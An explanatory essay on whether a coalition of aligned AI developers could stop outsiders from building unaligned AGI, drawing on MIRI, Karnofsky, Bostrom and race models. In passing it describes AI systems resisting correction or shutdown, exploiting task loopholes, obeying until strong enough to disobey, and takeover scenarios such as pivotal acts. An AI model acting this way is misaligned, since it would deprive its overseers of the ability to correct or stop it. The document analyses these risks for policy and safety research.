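# Whether a coalition of aligned AI projects could prevent unaligned AGI from being built

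## What the question asks, and two ways a coalition can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Many AI companies say they want to build AGI and then superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms humans at every task.

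One response is for careful developers to form a coalition, a group of laboratories or governments that coordinate to build AI carefully and to keep others from building it carelessly. Its members might be a few companies with a private agreement, or they might be states. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, propose a bloc led by the United States and China. The question is whether such a coalition, if it learned to build AI that does what its makers intend, could stop everyone else from building AGI that does not. Many of the writers who have worried longest about AI think it could not.

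### The terms

Aligned AI reliably pursues what its developers intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. Unaligned AGI pursues aims that its developers did not intend and cannot correct. A misbehaving chatbot is a nuisance, because its developers can retrain it or switch it off. The fear is that an AGI could be capable enough to stop them from doing either.

Aligned AI need not be good for everybody. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defines alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, such as its designers, its users or all of humanity. A group whose AGI matched its goals perfectly could use it to dominate everyone else. So a coalition might prevent unaligned AGI and still leave people living under a tyranny. That is a serious objection to some coalitions, but it doesn't affect whether they would prevent unaligned AGI.

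An outsider is any project that is able to work towards AGI and is not bound by the coalition. Examples include a rival company, a government that refused to sign, a secret programme inside a member state, and a group that has stolen a member's model.

Writers set different thresholds for AGI. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI writes about "STEM-level AGI", roughly a system that could match smart humans across all the work of a hard science. Scher and colleagues care most about superintelligence, but they would stop development before any AI could automate AI research, because they think such an AI might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher concedes that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. A coalition would therefore have to stop projects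 before anyone could show that they were dangerous.

### What "prevent" could mean

The least ambitious meaning is a delay of a few years, whose value depends on what people accomplish during it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and they say they do not know how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

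An indefinite ban requires more. The MIRI plan is a halt, an enforced stop to everyone's development of more capable AI until researchers have solved alignment, which could take decades. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) disputes that alignment will ever be solved. It argues that the values an AI should serve differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself, and that general guarantees about a complex system's behaviour may be unavailable even for a fixed set of values. If that is right, the halt would either become permanent or end when politicians decided that a partial solution was good enough.

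"Prevent" can also mean stopping a dangerous system after somebody has built it. In the discussion of Connor Leahy's *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, one commenter held that the world can survive an unsafe superintelligence as long as aligned systems have the great majority of the computing power. Another replied that the unsafe system would have to gain ground slowly and fail to sabotage its rivals, while developers under pressure built a safe one that ended up stronger. A third pointed out that some attacks need little computing power, such as helping someone obtain and release smallpox. The first commenter granted that defenders would have to use some of their resources to offset any advantage the attacker has, but thought a large enough majority would be enough.

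Nobody in that exchange had a measurement of how large the majority must be. This kind of prevention clearly needs a powerful aligned AI already operating, whereas a delay or a ban can in principle rely on inspectors and police.

### The alignment failure and the outsider failure

A coalition can fail in two ways. The first is the alignment failure, in which aligned AI proves too hard to build in time. The coalition then has nothing safe to deploy, and if it goes ahead anyway, it builds the unaligned AGI itself. The second is the outsider failure, in which the coalition builds a safe system but an outsider builds an unsafe one.

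The case for expecting the alignment failure rests partly on the record of ordinary software. Bensinger observes that secure and safety-critical programs have almost always lagged far behind fragile versions of the same programs, and that AGI developers would be attempting something newer and far more opaque while competing with less careful teams. Scher and colleagues add that jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a developer's restrictions) still work on current models, and that the models still exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers have tried to stop both. Good intentions do not help if developers cannot align the AI. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to people who want responsible developers to get there first by arguing that an AI does not get its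 preferences from the people closest to it.

This argument rests on present troubles and analogy, and it doesn't prove that alignment will fail. People who share the starting worry reach different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2022, assumed for the sake of argument that the default way of training powerful AI would produce systems that try to overpower humanity. He still judged the risk "serious but not inevitable".

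Now suppose the coalition has built an aligned AGI. An alignment method affects only the systems people apply it to. A training run in another country remains as dangerous as before unless its managers adopt the method or the coalition stops them.

Leahy thinks the situation is worse than that. He argues that unsafe superintelligence is vastly easier to build than the controllable kind and lies on the same technical path, so a project that learns how to build the controllable kind will also have learned how to build the unsafe kind. The coalition's own research could then equip an outsider through just one departing employee or one careful reader of its papers. Leahy concludes that a global ban has to come before any attempt at safe superintelligence.

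A commenter disputed the premise, arguing that anyone who builds a powerful AI for a purpose has to solve the safety problem along the way. Developers want AI that does what they ask, and GPT-3.5 was far more useful than GPT-3 because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback, a technique that came out of alignment work. The example is fair, but it doesn't fully support the commenter's claim, because GPT-3.5 could not have resisted its makers. Making a model pleasant enough to sell may also take much less work, and different work, than making a much stronger one trustworthy.

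Even if a safe system took only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, Karnofsky would find a field with many developers nerve-wracking, because only one of them has to skip the extra effort for a dangerous system to be built. Alignment research would reduce the outsider failure too if safe methods came to take so little extra effort, and were so well documented, that even careless developers used them by default, but that is a much higher bar than one coalition having one working system.

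*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay by Seth Herd, describes a somewhat different disaster that arises from the same gap. Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from their owners. Those owners could attempt a pivotal act, a single action that stops others from building AGI for a long time, but he thinks they may hesitate because it would be risky or bloody. AGIs that can improve themselves then multiply until some owner orders a first strike. Every AGI in this scenario may be aligned with its owner, so the disaster is strictly a case of misuse. It is still relevant to the outsider failure because both require somebody beyond the coalition's reach to have AGI. Herd thinks the world could live for a while, though not indefinitely, with a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments.

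If a halt keeps anyone from building AGI, the coalition does not need an aligned one and does not have to finish the alignment work before a rival builds its own. Scher says that a plan for American companies to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. A halt that held could leave decades. It might therefore avoid the alignment failure altogether, but it would depend entirely on the coalition's ability to restrain outsiders by ordinary means.

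*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but sets out a reply to this. Progress in alignment may come mostly from progress at the frontier of AI, in which case a halt would slow the research it was supposed to make time for. How much this matters depends on what researchers could still learn from the models they already have. Scher and colleagues give evidence for both sides. They note that jailbreaks remain unsolved, which would give researchers work for a good while during a halt, but they also expect the hardest alignment problems to show up only in more advanced systems.

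### Soares's list

In 2022 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, described his rough model for why he put the chance of AI catastrophe within current lifetimes above 90%. Some readers thought he was predicting an oddly specific disaster. He replied that disaster was the default and that survival depended on many conditions, which he listed in three groups.

The first group concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to keep others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation also needs time, so for several years it must probably be the only one able to build AGI, or all the others must be cautious and friendly too. Governments must not intervene in ways that wreck the attempt. The second group is technical. Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an AGI to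 study. The third group concerns the organisation itself. Its managers must be able to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one under great pressure, its staff must not split into rival teams, and nobody may leak the technology.

The technical conditions guard against the alignment failure, and most of the conditions about the world guard against the outsider failure. A team could meet every condition in one group and none in the other, but the two failures are connected. For example, a leak creates or strengthens an outsider. It also shortens the coalition's lead, the time by which it is ahead of the most advanced outsider, leaving less time to work out alignment. Soares describes the stakes as the difference between having three years and having six months to work out alignment once AGI is within reach.

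Soares warns against estimating the chance of survival by multiplying the probabilities of each condition. The conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the next, so the chance of survival is greater than the product. Suppose a coalition has a 50% chance of aligning its AI and a 50% chance of restraining outsiders. If the two are independent, it achieves both 25% of the time. If both depend entirely on the same underlying competence, it achieves both 50% of the time, and adding more conditions of the same kind would not lower that figure.

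Soares took little comfort from his own caveat because he thought the common factor was humanity's general competence, and he pointed to the American government's handling of COVID-19 as a sample of it. This is a judgement about institutions rather than AI, and a reader may reasonably disagree with it. One of his readers also noticed that the model rests on the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If people could stop such a system after its release, several of the conditions would be less strict.

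Bensinger gave the shortest version of the pessimistic argument in 2023, as a premise he called "inadequacy". The premise is that there will very probably be no breakthrough in either alignment or global coordination before STEM-level AGI is invented. He counts AGI as invented when a developer first correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year.

Both breakthroughs are missing, but a coordination breakthrough could hold AGI back while researchers worked on alignment, whereas outsiders could ignore an alignment breakthrough unless it let someone use AGI to stop them. Bensinger admits that the premise claims more than he needs, since a breakthrough might come and still fall short. He also admits that MIRI had never written up a central case for the premise. He was pessimistic partly because, as he wrote in April 2023, neither the machine-learning field nor the wider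 world was taking the danger seriously, though he added that this could change. Scher and colleagues report that by late 2025 tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe, but they also say that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist.

### Acting, or leaving the field to others

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky describes the dilemma of a careful developer, an imagined company called Magma. It could build world-changing AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. If Magma goes ahead, its AI may turn out to have unintended goals and seize control, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, someone else may deploy a similar system, probably with less care, which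 he calls inaction risk. His later essay *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compares this dilemma to a race in which moving too fast sets off a mine and moving too slowly hands the lead to someone more reckless.

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* distinguishes the alignment problem from the deployment problem. The alignment problem is how to build AI that performs as intended. The deployment problem is how and when to build and release powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close competitors are to building it.

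Magma has to weigh the risk of going ahead with its own system against the risk of holding back. Let *a* be the chance that its system causes a catastrophe, *b* the chance that an outsider's does if Magma holds back, and *c* the chance that an outsider's does even though Magma has a safe system running. Holding back carries a risk of *b*, and going ahead carries a risk of *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 10% and *b* is 30%. If Magma's safe system cuts the outsiders' risk to 5%, going ahead carries a total risk of 14.5% and looks far better than waiting. If it cuts that risk only to 25%, the total is 32.5%, and Magma should have waited. If it doesn't cut that risk at all, Magma can never justify the danger of building it on these grounds.

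Karnofsky believes that aligned AI could do a lot about them. It might find and patch security holes before hostile systems exploit them, improve the monitoring of other projects, or speed up alignment research whose results Magma could share with competitors. He writes that a big enough success in that research could nearly eliminate action risk and substantially reduce inaction risk. He also warns that any developer will find it easy to believe that its own systems are the safe ones, which amounts to underestimating *a*.

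### Small chances, repeated

Inaction risk accumulates over time, because a coalition has to prevent every outsider from building an unaligned AGI every year for as long as the danger lasts. If each of *n* outsiders has an independent chance *p* of building one in any given year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). For ten outsiders at 2% a year over ten years, that is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

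| Outsiders | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one unaligned AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | about 87% |
| 2 | 2% | about 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | about 18% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the yearly chance for any real project, and the table doesn't estimate how likely catastrophe is. It does show that a coalition can lower its risk of failure by reducing the number of outsiders or by making each one less likely to succeed. In the table, cutting the number of outsiders from ten to two still leaves a one-in-three chance of failure within a decade.

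The weakest assumption is that the outsiders' chances are independent. Outsiders read the same papers and buy the same chips, and they may all be stuck on the same unsolved problem. If in any year either all ten succeed or none does, still with a 2% chance for each, the ten amount to one outsider and the ten-year risk drops from 87% to about 18%. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 4% for everyone or zero for everyone, the average is still 2%, but the ten-year risk is about 49%. Such correlation lowers the ten-year risk as long as the average chance stays fixed. A leaked training method or a fall in the price of chips would increase the risk, because it would raise every outsider's chance at once.

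A permanent ban is also harder to maintain than a delay, because the risk accumulates each year. If each of ten outsiders has a constant 0.2% chance per year of building unaligned AGI, the coalition has a 50% chance of failing within about 35 years and is almost certain to fail eventually. At 2%, the chance of failure reaches 50% in under three and a half years. An imperfectly enforced ban could still hold indefinitely if the yearly chance kept falling fast enough. For example, if it started at 2% for each of the ten outsiders and halved every year, the total risk would level off at about 33%.

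## Why some developers would go ahead anyway

The usual argument is that some developers would neither join a coalition nor stop working towards AGI, because they see its benefits and do not foresee a catastrophe. AGI would be worth an enormous amount to its owner, in money, military strength or cures for disease. These developers aren't persuaded by warnings, which they think are mistaken, and they won't join a coalition if that means giving up something valuable for protection against a danger they don't believe in.

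*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an old case of this kind. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin did not intend this damage, and the restraint of everyone else who could have imported rabbits did not prevent it.

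Some AI developers may, like Austin, think the risk is negligible. Others may see the risk and accept it because they would keep most of the gains while everyone shared the losses. Others may fear the technology but build it anyway because they think a rival would do worse. A coalition would need to offer each group something different.

### Developers who think the risk is negligible

The best case for this view starts with the record so far. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is worried about future systems but says that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. As one of Leahy's critics pointed out, companies also have a commercial reason to fix misbehaviour. AGI may also be further off than its promoters claim. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's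 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. A developer who believes all this can reasonably expect to notice problems and correct them along the way, but the record covers only systems too weak to resist correction.

Larger surveys show that this confidence is a minority view among researchers, but not a rare one. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The survey asked for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three wordings of the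 question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The spread of risk estimates matters more to a coalition than the average, because the most confident developers are the most likely to go ahead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that in the previous round, in 2023, the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. So about one researcher in twenty, some 66 people, put the risk at zero or very close to it. Most of them will never control enough computing power to build AGI, but a coalition could not count on every well-funded project being run by someone from the more worried half.

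These figures are uncertain. About 10% of the people invited to the latest round replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

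Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argues that the framing of the extinction question inflates the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group randomly assigned different versions of the question, and that in 2023 every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have created the result, but all the versions could share a bias, since each one raised the idea of extinction. In a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the survey, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

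The latest survey also suggests that many researchers see a serious risk and don't want to slow down. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the people who answered this question resemble those who answered the extinction question, at least 14% of researchers both gave a 10% or higher chance of disaster and preferred the current pace or a faster one. (The 51% who gave at least 10% and the 63% who did not want to slow down add up to 114%, so the two groups must overlap.)

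Inside the leading companies, the overlap may be larger. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes. At Anthropic, he said, the stakes were "well-understood" but the company was "locked in a race". *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates that colleagues and former colleagues elsewhere in the industry then gave. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.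 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

People who speak up after a resignation like Coxon's are not a random sample of their profession. But the leaders of these companies had heard the warning years before. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a priority. That same year, China, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

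The argument that some developers will go ahead does not have to assume they are ignorant of the risks. That assumption makes the argument easier to state, but it may not be true of the developers closest to AGI.

### How well-meaning developers go wrong

Even if every developer wants only the common good and weighs the evidence honestly, one of them may go ahead with a project that they should all leave alone. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the project. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

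In their model, a project has a true value that nobody knows. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the developer goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time.

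With five developers, the project stays unbuilt only if all five refrain. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 82%. The arithmetic is the same as for several outsiders who each have a small yearly chance. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which in a large group is usually too high.

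Developers could reduce this risk by sharing their estimates. If five of them average their estimates and act on the result, most of the error cancels out, and they wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time. A majority vote works nearly as well. But developers are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. The table shows how often five developers would build the harmful project under the model's other assumptions.

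| How the five decide | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own estimate | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| By majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| On the average of their estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

Correlation makes the curse milder, just as it lowers the risk from many outsiders, but it also makes sharing information less effective. At a correlation of 0.5, sharing information still cuts the danger from 41% to 10%, but most of the remaining danger comes from errors that discussion among the five would not expose.

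A shared bias is worse than a shared random error. If hope of commercial gain raised every developer's estimate by half a standard deviation, each would wrongly go ahead 31% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84% of the time.

Developers who cannot talk to each other can still help by being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues advise each developer to ask what the project would be worth if that developer's estimate were the highest, since that is when its decision matters. In one version of their model, four developers do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. When the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that at least one goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

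Another remedy is to let a group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. This precedent is encouraging, but the moratorium lasted less than a year, and scientists only had to postpone experiments, not give up a commercial or military prize. A vote may also fail to bind everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere. Four will respect a vote, while the fifth wants a vote but will act whatever the result. A developer outside the coalition that won't accept the group's decision is in the fifth nation's position.

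The curse can also hurt the coalition, because it applies to any decision that a single party can block. If five governments must all ratify a treaty whose true value is +1, and each makes the same kind of error as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. A coalition that needs every member's consent to act could fail to stop outsiders for this reason alone.

The model fits AGI least well in assuming that a project has the same value no matter who carries it out. Most AI developers seem to think AGI would be safer or fairer in their own hands, which is partly why their estimates of its value differ. Pooling evidence about the technology would not resolve this disagreement.

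Another objection is that if people had always deferred to their peers, they might have lost many good things that mavericks did. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, when other pressures to conform were strong, but they think those pressures have weakened in modern science, where originality wins prizes. A leaked document also cannot end the human race, so the successes of past mavericks are weak evidence about AGI.

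### Private gains and shared losses

Developers may also act out of self-interest. A company that builds AGI would keep much of the profit, while the harm from a disaster would fall on everyone. It could therefore have good reason to release a system that is far too dangerous from society's point of view.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that better alignment can make this problem worse. A developer would hold back a very unsafe system because releasing it would be bad for the developer too, while a very safe system would be good for everybody. A system in the "dangerous valley" between these is safe enough for the developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the rest of the world.

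An example with invented figures shows how wide the valley can be. Suppose the developer would gain 10 units from a working system and society as a whole would gain 30, while in a disaster the developer would lose 40 and society 3,000. On average, the developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below about 1%. If alignment research cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to 15%, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have held back, leaving society worse off on average.

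Extinction would also kill a developer's managers and everyone they love, which should make them more careful than a factory owner who lives upwind of the factory's pollution. But a manager who counts only their own death still ignores almost all of the loss. Some people might also accept a substantial chance of dying for wealth, fame or the hope that AGI would cure a disease they have.

Such developers already know the danger, so further warnings wouldn't help much. Their incentives would have to change. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let regulators block a release that carries more risk than society will accept. They also suggest tight security around trained models so that reckless groups cannot steal them. Both measures work only on developers the regulator has authority over. A developer outside that authority could be a company in a country that issues no such licences,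 or the government responsible for issuing them.

### Fear of a worse rival

Fear of a rival can persuade people to develop a technology they believe is dangerous. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He thought the discovery threatened mankind and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

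*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between AI developers. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

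Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The quantity *μ* measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the levels of safety at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

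The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams gives up a small amount of safety *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if *μ* is at least *en*, the team chooses complete safety. Teams therefore tend to take fewer precautions when there are more rivals or when enmity *e* is higher.

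If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take fewer safety precautions. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters, and the leader chooses a level of safety equal to that gap divided by *e*. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
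|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If teams do have information, it may be safer for them to know every team's capability or only their own, depending on the enmity between them and how much skill matters.

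Merging teams usually lowers the risk, which favours a coalition. But it can raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3.0% with two, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model stops when somebody builds the first AI, so it leaves out an outsider who builds one after a careful team has won. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a commenter suggested that teams might need some safety to make their AI effective in the real world. In that case safety would add to capability instead of subtracting from it. That seems right for faults that show up before release, but this incentive offers no protection against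 an AI that works well until it is strong enough to disobey.

The model still shows that a disaster can happen without any misjudgement. In it, each team knows exactly how dangerous its AI will be and accepts the danger because the other teams are doing the same. Real developers also misjudge. If two companies each go ahead because they think the other would be more careless, at least one of them is wrong.

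What developers know about each other also affects whether the race can be stopped. In the 2026 interview study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If Armstrong and colleagues' model is right, this secrecy might calm a race slightly. But it would also make an agreement harder to check, and they warn that secrecy interferes with building trust.

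### Whether racing pays

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in the racers' own interest. They argue that it would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and undermine safety research. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. In their view, cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would protect a country from domination by an adversary at much lower risk.

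Some of this argument should persuade even a government that thinks unaligned AGI is a fantasy. A nuclear-armed rival might react violently to losing the race whether or not the winner's AI is aligned, and winning is worth less to anyone if it doesn't bring domination. In the race model, making losing less terrible would lower enmity. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 83% to 67%, which still leaves a very dangerous race.

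The reply is weaker against companies, because a company doesn't need to dominate the world to profit from being first. It can earn money at each stage on the way to AGI. A manager who thinks the risk is negligible would also think Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wrong about most of the downsides they describe.

The conclusion that racing is in nobody's self-interest also depends on an alternative being available. In the race model, all the teams would be better off if they all took full precautions, yet each would lose by being the only one to do so. This argument gives a government good reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't show that the government should stop if the other side refuses, which is when outsiders are dangerous.

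If the first country to build AGI could not dominate its rivals, a careful coalition that built it first might also be unable to make outsiders stop. It is therefore inconsistent to hope that a winning coalition will police the world while reassuring the losers that its victory would change little.

### Whether confident leaders would accept a limit

A more hopeful reply is that developers who expect to succeed should welcome a binding limit, provided it also binds their rivals. The race model supports this for one kind of limit, an enforced rule that every team take full precautions. Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Without the rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so its race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With the rule, the leader would still win, because every team would slow down equally. Its expected payoff would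 rise from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both should agree to the rule.

A halt is different because nobody would get AGI. If the leader thinks its own system has a 95% chance of working safely, it would accept a halt only if it valued a world without AGI more than 95% as much as a world in which it had succeeded. The more confident a developer is, the less a halt appeals to it. So the reply works best for common safety standards and fails for exactly the confident outsiders who make a halt necessary. Even standards help only if somebody knows which precautions would be sufficient, and nobody yet knows this for superintelligence.

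Developers who go ahead only because they fear a rival are the most likely to accept a halt, since it removes their reason for building. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI researcher Jason Wolfe wrote in September 2026 that no single company or country could solve the problem on its own. Several companies paused work or called for coordination that year, but a company gives up little by publicly calling for everyone to slow down unless it then has to slow down alone.

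An offer to join could also attract developers who don't fear a catastrophe, if they would gain more by joining than by staying out. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models a group whose members share knowledge and submit to random audits. Members gain more from the shared pool as more of them contribute, and the group can cut off anyone caught cheating. Young argues that cooperation can be stable if the benefits of sharing are large enough, the audits are affordable and the penalties are credible. The model's payoffs don't include a catastrophe, so a developer who dismissed every warning might still accept an invitation to get access to the members' research.

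However, the proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone observes everything, while Young's audits miss a fifth of the cheating they examine. A developer that has just pulled ahead also benefits least from the pool and has the most to gain by leaving. Because members would share their trained models under the plan, a member that left could take much of the coalition's work with it.

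Company leaders may not get to choose whether to go ahead. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator was in place and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including a majority of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. One poll, taken before Congress had received the bill, is weak evidence that it would pass. If it did pass, American companies would have to obey it whatever their leaders believed about the risk, but developers in other countries would be as free to go ahead as before.

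## The argument that an aligned AI could not safely stop the others

Some developers will go ahead despite every warning, so a coalition with an aligned AGI might try to use it to stop them. In 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AGI strong enough to do this would also be strong enough to kill everyone, and that nobody was on course to align such a system. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* and AI researcher Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* both quote and examine his argument.

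### Yudkowsky's dilemma

If one careful project decides not to build a dangerous AGI, another can still build one. Yudkowsky pointed out that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build one. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He thought an agreement among the powerful developers to hold back would only postpone this, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

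A coalition therefore can't succeed just by building something harmless. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is harmless, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The coalition needs a pivotal act. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He did not recommend this, and chose it because it slightly overstates how powerful the act would have to be.

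Yudkowsky's next premise is that "there are no pivotal weak acts". A weak act would use an AI that is passively safe, meaning too limited to do enormous damage even if its aims are wrong. He reasons that the people running other projects will resist, and that they are about as clever as the people trying to stop them. If the coalition cannot stop them today, it needs an AI that can do things its own members could not have worked out, and such an AI is no longer weak enough to be passively safe.

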